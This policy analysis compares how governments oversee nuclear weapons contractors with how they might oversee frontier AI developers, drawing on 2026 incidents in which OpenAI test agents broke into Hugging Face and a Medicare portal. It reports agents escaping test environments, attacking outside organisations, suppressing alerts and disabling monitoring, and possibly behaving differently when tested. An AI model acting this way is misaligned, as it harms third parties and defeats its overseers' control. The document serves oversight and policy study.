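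The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past tests and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox for security tips. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

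| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion, and the Australian government then added a shorter delay of its own. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Australia depended entirely on OpenAI to learn of the breach, whereas Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it and was looking for the culprit.

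The government's first account also seems to have been too reassuring. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contact with three other public websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the later timeline, based on documents the government gave to parliament, includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, just before the Medicare breach.

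### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, which was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) also promised oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee.

The most independent investigation came from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI agreed to let them work at its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It also supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

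OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. One of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, was OpenAI's idea. The agreement left out several questions that matter to a government:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
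- whether its own investigation and planned corrections were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR said that none of the removals were important to its conclusions, except those noted in the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Agents using the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The investigators also found mistakes in the model's analysis and expected that others remained.

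METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it was also under pressure because companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected some of its wording and redactions, but METR stood by its conclusions. The board that investigated the burst drum from Los Alamos had more freedom and even criticised the Energy Department.

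Just before the agreement, METR had published a proposal asking for broader access. It wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reader commenting on a copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, suggested that the law should require companies to accept such investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

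### What OpenAI changed voluntarily

OpenAI began stopping the cybersecurity test within about a day of the alert on 19 July. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It described several further steps in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.
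- It required automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in tests.
- It told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It published its findings and let METR publish separately.

No regulator or court had ordered these steps, with the partial exception of the company's safety committee. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement on security. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. California therefore already had some legal influence over how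 OpenAI managed safety, but the committee was part of the company.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had used similar monitoring before July, but not on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

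### Gaps in the reporting laws

California already had a safety law for frontier AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

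SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

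The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether either break-in would qualify, especially because the main model in the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

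New York passed its own AI safety law in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, pointed out that state laws largely ask companies to write their own safety plans and then follow them. This approach resembles the contractor assurance systems at nuclear sites, except that at those sites a field office can also carry out its own checks.

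OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law that would require monitoring models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The rule would directly address both of the 2026 incidents. It would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its own models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations.

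### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. No safety law covered the break-in, so he relied on broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger a community. He alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

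According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These incidents were not necessarily all attacks on other organisations.

California wants the court to:

- order changes to OpenAI's practices, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)
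- make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it gained unfairly
- impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be very small. They would total $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it might count differently. By comparison, Los Alamos National Security lost about $57 million in fees for the year of the burst drum. The court-ordered changes could therefore matter more than the penalties, because they would give a judge power to enforce safeguards that OpenAI has so far adopted by choice.

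OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards and said the company had cooperated with Bonta. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. No court has yet decided whether the company broke the law.

### Questions from Congress

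Federal politicians had to ask OpenAI for information too. House members requested incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided some of them a week later. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent it 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

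Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests when it knew that agents were misbehaving. He cited METR's report, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR did not investigate at what point OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own report supports part of his accusation. Staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. However, OpenAI first removed some credentials and blocked the weakness it knew about. It did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while the attack was happening.

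### Australia plans a regulator

Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation in September. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly.

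The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. This would address a difficulty in prosecuting OpenAI under existing law, since no person had told the agent to break in. Marles had said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But in November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. The victim was a government agency, so the government could presumably have made that report itself.

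OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### How the response would differ at a government-owned site

| Step | After an accident at an NNSA site | After OpenAI's incidents |
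|---|---|---|
| Access | Government staff already work at the site | Officials ask for information or issue subpoenas; METR entered by invitation |
| Investigation | The Energy Department can appoint a board | OpenAI investigated itself and limited METR's questions |
| Stopping work | The operator or the government can do it | OpenAI did it; California wants a court to order safeguards |
| Rating | The NNSA evaluates the operator every year | No government rating |
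| Fee | The contracting officer can cut it without a trial | No operating fee; California must win its case to recover money |
| Replacement | The government can choose another operator | The government does not own the company or its models |

OpenAI's decision to stop work had a precedent at Los Alamos, where the director did the same in 2004. The bigger difference was that NNSA staff helped decide which activities at Los Alamos could restart, whereas OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming some of its research.

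Unlike the University of California in 2004, OpenAI had to pay for its own pause. This gives it a stronger financial reason to prevent another incident, but also a reason to restart too early, particularly if its competitors have not paused.

A government contract would not necessarily have produced a faster penalty. The NNSA took ten months to complete its fee cut after the drum burst. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, but a judgment may take much longer because Bonta has to prove that OpenAI broke the law.

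The federal government buys OpenAI's models, but if it dropped the company as a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, OpenAI would still be in charge of its own research. California has not asked the court to put anyone else in charge.

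## Which parts of defence contracting fit private AI developers

The federal government could cut the operator's fee at Los Alamos, and later replace the operator, because it owned the laboratory and paid for nearly all the work there. It does not own Anthropic or OpenAI, and it is only one of their many customers. Measures that depend on ownership or payment therefore work badly on private AI developers, but those that need only a legal right to enter, ask questions and publish the answers could work much better.

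### Five sources of power over an operator

| Source of power | Nuclear weapons site | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns the land, buildings and equipment | The developer owns its models and buys or rents computing power |
| Main customer | The government | Businesses and consumers |
| Resident inspectors | Field office staff, plus safety board inspectors at some sites | None; outsiders come by invitation |
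| Running costs | The government reimburses them | The developer pays them |
| Workforce | Most staff stay when the operator leaves | Staff can join a rival |

A government that took over Anthropic would get much less than a self-contained laboratory. The company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The government would have to take on or renegotiate these commitments. It could easily copy a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. But a leading model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, as Schneier and Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). To build the next model, the government would need the developer's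 staff.

Those staff would have good reasons to leave. Few employers outside the weapons programme need someone who can machine plutonium, whereas several companies compete for AI researchers. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

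Officials also don't approve a private developer's budget. The NNSA can refuse to reimburse a laboratory for its managers' bonuses, but the government has no such control over pay at OpenAI. Private funding has one advantage for safety, however. A developer loses sales when it has to withdraw a model, and Hausman's study of nuclear power stations suggests that owners take more care when a shutdown costs them money.

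The government has made a small start on inspection. In June 2026 an executive order directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give them up to 30 days' access to some advanced models before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The scheme would not have helped much with the Hugging Face break-in a month later, because that happened during an internal test.

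### Eleven hours of revenue

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth very little to the company compared with its other business:

1. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year.
2. On 31 October 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes.
3. Dividing $100 million by $81 billion gives 0.12 percent, or about 11 hours of sales.

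The share would be slightly larger for OpenAI, which has annualised revenue of nearly $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Even if the Pentagon had spent its full $200 million with OpenAI in one year, it would have provided only 0.4 percent of that revenue.

Los Alamos National Security, by contrast, could earn $63.4 million in fees for fiscal 2014, nearly all of it from government agencies. After the drum burst, the NNSA took away about $57 million, or 90 percent. To take away the same share of Anthropic's revenue, a customer would have to spend about $73 billion a year with the company.

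This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a developer pays its costs out of revenue, while an operator receives its fee on top of its costs. Anthropic's profit is a fairer measure. PYMNTS reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter of 2026, which works out at about $7.4 billion in profit a year. Even if the Pentagon agreement had been all profit, it would have equalled only about 1.4 percent of that.

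Two other facts narrow the gap a little. Other agencies and defence contractors also bought Claude, so the government accounted for more of Anthropic's revenue than the agreement alone did. The owners of Los Alamos National Security, such as Bechtel and the University of California, had plenty of other income. Even so, withholding a fee is a serious penalty for a laboratory operator but trivial for a large AI developer.

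### Shutting down a product by export control

On 12 June 2026 the government put far more pressure on Anthropic without using a contract. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

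The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help users find weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reportedly discovered the method and took it to the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

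The order worked like a stop-work order at a nuclear site, but came with much less explanation. After the 2004 shutdown, Los Alamos had a list of problems to fix before it could restart, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such list. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter, complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding.

The government can therefore hurt a private developer badly, but it lacks milder, more predictable measures between buying less and shutting a product down. The table shows how five ways of filling that gap would apply to an accident like OpenAI's, in which agents in an internal test break into another company.

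| Option | Seeing records and questioning staff | Stopping the tests | Financial penalty | Replacing the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms in purchases | If the contract allows it | No | Payments under that contract | No |
| Security clearances | Only for classified work | Only classified tests | Loss of classified contracts | Only on classified work |
| Government-funded research centre | If the developer agrees | No | No | No |
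| Government-owned project run by a contractor | Yes | Yes | The operator's fee | Yes |
| Inspection by law | Yes | If the law allows it | Fines | No |

### Safety terms in ordinary purchases

A government that buys AI services could copy the contract clause under which the Los Alamos operator lost its fee. Payment would depend on safety, and the developer would have to report serious incidents by a deadline, keep its records and let investigators question its staff. After a failure, the agency could withhold payment or decline to renew.

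The terms could also protect the government if a supplier leaves or fails. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests that developers that receive public money or computing power should promise to keep critical public services running. They could also leave safety documents with a third party. Such terms would have helped the Pentagon, which needed months to remove Claude from its systems.

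The amount of money at stake limits what safety terms in a contract can achieve, and the buyer may not want them. The Pentagon tried to use its contract with Anthropic to remove safety restrictions. An agency that wants a more capable product quickly has some of the same reasons to overlook a risk as the company selling the product.

Because AI suppliers compete, a government's threat to leave one is more believable than it is at a weapons laboratory. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and it promised not to depend on one provider again. But leaving protects only the customer that leaves. Hugging Face was not a party to any government contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI could have continued the same tests after losing such a contract.

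### Clearances for buildings and staff

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information, and its staff need personal clearances. Officials can inspect how the company protects secrets and can take a clearance away. Anthropic has been through this vetting, so this part of defence contracting already applies to AI developers.

Clearance rules are best suited to preventing theft. Without government help, a private company may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights, according to RAND research cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Officials could require a developer to keep the weights on protected computers and vet everyone who can copy them.

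The rules would have done little about the accidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents did not steal state secrets and a trustworthy employee can still run a badly designed test. Clearances don't reliably stop leaks either. In 2006, police found classified documents from Los Alamos in a subcontractor's home, even though the lab had some of the strictest rules in the country.

Extending clearances to a whole company would also have other drawbacks. The United States normally grants them only to citizens, so a developer would have to keep its foreign researchers away from its best models, as Anthropic briefly had to in June. Secrecy would also make outside checks harder. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse would keep some work outside the most secret part of a government project, including research on how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI, so that more experts, including foreign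 ones, could take part.

### A research centre that tests models

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federally funded research and development centre for AI, like Los Alamos or Sandia, under the Department of Commerce. It would study models that companies have already trained, which costs far less than building new ones. Its staff would look for security weaknesses, develop standard tests and advise on export controls.

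A small version of the proposed centre, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be comparable to an existing software centre that has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, and a leading developer would replace its models several times in that period.

A centre like this could not enforce anything after an accident, much like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the energy secretary can reject. But inspectors who don't understand the technology can't enforce much either. Britain's Ministry of Defence had to borrow staff from the Atomic Weapons Establishment to oversee that company's work, and METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read OpenAI's records.

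Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the government should hire such people directly. They argue that years of contracting out technical work have left agencies dependent on expensive consultants and less able to judge what they buy. A research centre would solve only part of this problem, because its researchers would work for a contractor and the department would still need someone on its own staff who knew enough to question them.

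The Federation of American Scientists also cites advice that good sponsors decide what a research centre should achieve and let its staff decide how. That may be sensible for research, but it is dangerous when applied to safety. The field office at Y-12 followed much the same rule before the break-in.

### Proposals for public ownership

Most people who expect more state control of AI companies expect the government to add powers one at a time, a process sometimes called soft nationalisation, rather than seize a company. They reason that officials care mainly about particular dangers, such as foreign theft or cyberattacks, and can control those without the cost and legal trouble of ownership. Kalash lists some of the usual methods, including shareholdings, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and argues that by this definition the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

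The events of 2026 mostly support that prediction. Within four months, the government excluded Anthropic from defence work and forced two of its models offline, without buying any shares in the company. But these were separate decisions under different laws, and neither let officials keep monitoring what happened inside the company. A government can gain a lot of power over a developer this way without learning much about its safety.

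Hastings-Woodhouse considers the opposite extreme, a single government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create one, but proposes rules to make it safer if it does:

- Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
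- Before each major step, such as using a new model inside the project, the developers would have to present evidence that it was safe.
- A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve the step by more than a simple majority.
- A separate team would estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk would not also be the ones measuring it.

The proposed board would have the form of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the binding power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The binding power would correct the safety board's main weakness, but politicians would still have to fill the new board's seats, and vacancies have already left the safety board without a quorum. If an AI project's board lost its quorum, the project would have to stop or its leaders would have to ignore the rule.

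Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage in a single project, which is that it could set strict limits without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. But governments also put operators under pressure. The Treasury agreed job cuts at Sellafield before anyone knew whether they were safe, and Los Alamos has had to make more plutonium parts while its safety upgrades run late. A project the government started to beat another country might be under even more pressure.

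Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon them. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and local or regional public utilities would run the computers. They argue that Congress could then direct AI towards public needs instead of profit. Investors did not look close to abandoning the companies in November 2026, when Anthropic had just reported its second adjusted quarterly profit in a row.

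They would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. This would give up freedom from civil service pay, one of the main benefits of the laboratory model. If the best-paid researchers went to the remaining private companies, the government would own an organisation that no longer built the most capable models.

Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* makes the broadest case for public ownership. Daalder argues that if AI is as dangerous as its developers believe, governments should own and control it as they do nuclear weapons. Competing companies and countries will not restrain themselves, because each fears that a less careful rival will win. Daalder also suggests that the European Union should buy Anthropic.

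The comparison leaves out the private companies and universities that run America's weapons sites. Government ownership did not prevent the break-in at Y-12 or the burst drum. If the European Union bought Anthropic, it would still have to supervise the company, and it would need people who knew how to do that.

### Critics and the cost of concentrated power

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and smaller government stakes in them. Thierer argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that a government that owned part of the industry would end up choosing which firms and technologies to support. He considers taxes and general regulations better ways to deal with the risks.

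The nuclear cases partly support this argument. The weapons sites have so few possible operators that the same companies keep returning in new combinations, and a single government AI project would have even less competition. Hausman's findings on reactors also support competition, but only under a strict regulator, so they support regulating private developers more than leaving them unregulated.

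Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. A president's decision to launch a weapon kills people directly, whereas a company's decision to release a model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear policy also has no equivalent to the public release of such a powerful tool. These differences are a good reason not to copy rules about launching weapons, but a weaker objection to copying rules about accidents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any release.

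Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. At present the chief executives of a few companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Public ownership would move many of those decisions to the president and presidential appointees, who answer to voters but also control the army and the police.

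The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests a possible drawback of government ownership. As a private company, Anthropic could give up the Pentagon's business and keep its ban on the mass surveillance of Americans. A contractor running a government-owned model would find it much harder to refuse, because the government could change the model's rules itself or hire another contractor. People who trust elected officials more than executives might welcome that, but every later administration would inherit the same powers, including administrations that the people who created those powers would not trust.

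Government ownership also creates conflicts of interest. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be a developer's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and proposes putting any shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power. Britain's Ministry of Defence made a similar separation when it became both owner and customer of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, giving each role to a different team.

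Britain's independent nuclear regulator is probably the more important protection. It inspects the Atomic Weapons Establishment and prosecuted Sellafield Ltd while the state owned it. The US Department of Energy both owns its weapons sites and enforces the nuclear safety rules there. If a government took over an AI developer, the British arrangement would be safer. Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit the proposed board to technical safety, so that it could halt a model but not decide how the country should use one.

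### Inspection by law

A law can give the government access to a private company without making it an owner or a customer. The leading American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would not require a developer to get a licence. Instead, the government would license independent organisations to check developers' work. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the main duties and powers:

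- Developers would report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control over a model, to a new official at the Department of Commerce.
- The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. It could see their unredacted records at any time.
- If the organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
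- The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, or for 90 days after a full written finding.
- Breaking the reporting or auditing rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation, and defying a suspension order up to $10 million.

The reporting duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's law because nobody was hurt. The power to suspend might not have applied, because the secretary would have to find a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and copying four collections of code would not clearly meet that test.

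A suspension order would have to be much clearer than the June directive. The secretary would need to give reasons and list the conditions for lifting the order, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. The bill would also stop other federal officials from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe, though they might still be able to use export controls by giving a different reason.

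Suspension would matter much more than the fines. Anthropic takes in about $220 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day for one violation would cost it less than half a percent of its revenue. Prosecutors would have to prove many violations at once before the fines put much financial pressure on a company of that size.

One of the bill's two weaknesses familiar from the nuclear sites is its vague standard, which would accept a developer's precautions if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. Officials at Hanford and Idaho called their operators' systems effective without defining the word, and the new verifiers could do much the same unless the department wrote more precise rules.

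Nuclear regulators can be stricter because they can estimate some of the risks they regulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor's designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet fully prove the safety of models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project with strict standards would probably have to pause. A strict licensing law would have the same effect on private companies, which helps explain why legislators have preferred audits.

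The other weakness is that developers would choose the organisations that check them. A verifier that reported too many problems might lose its client. METR had a similar worry, that companies would stop inviting outside investigators. The sponsors seem aware of this problem, since the bill would require GAO to report every year on the verifiers' independence. It would be safer for the government to assign a verifier to each company.

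OpenAI supports the compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier safety. A revision published on 19 November would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues thought it was still unclear what they would do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

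### What could be copied first

Of the nuclear measures, replacing the operator while keeping the facility is the hardest to apply to AI developers. It works at Los Alamos because the buildings, the plutonium and most of the staff stay in place. At an AI developer, the managers who would have to leave may also own much of the company, and the researchers could follow them. The government could prepare to replace the operator only by owning the computers first. The Department of Energy's Argonne laboratory may be moving towards such ownership. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory asked for partners to help build and use an AI computing centre with 100,000 processors on its grounds.

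Accident investigation would be much easier to copy. After the drum burst, the Energy Department's board could examine both the operator and the department's own field offices. An AI accident board would need the legal power to demand records and question staff, but would not need a contract with the developer. The FRONTIER Act's reports and audits would not by themselves create such a board. The law should also make developers preserve the model involved and its logs, because METR's investigators could not run the main model from the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI withdrew it. The drum investigation took 14 months, so an AI board would have to publish early findings to influence the next model.

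Resident inspectors would also be practical because only a few companies build the most capable models. The inspectors would need to see internal tests and security alerts as well as finished products. An inspector might have agreed with OpenAI's on-call team in June 2026 that its test did not need to stop. But someone outside the company would have known about the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and could have asked for a second opinion.

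The inspectors would need technical knowledge and clear authority, both of which officials at Y-12 lacked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the board of a government project the same access to data centres, information and people as the contractors who work there. Inspectors at a private company could have similar access and the right to pause a test for a few hours while someone more senior reviewed it.

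Published safety ratings might work better for AI than they do at nuclear sites. The ratings at Acea, the Italian utility, depended on frequent purchases and a choice of suppliers. Government agencies and businesses also buy AI services often, and Schneier and Sanders consider the leading models largely interchangeable. A developer with a poor rating could therefore lose other customers within months, as well as its government contracts.

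The ratings would be more reliable if they measured a company's practices rather than its model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Inspectors could record whether the company monitors every internal test, how quickly it tells the victims of an incident, and whether an employee who sees something wrong can stop the work.
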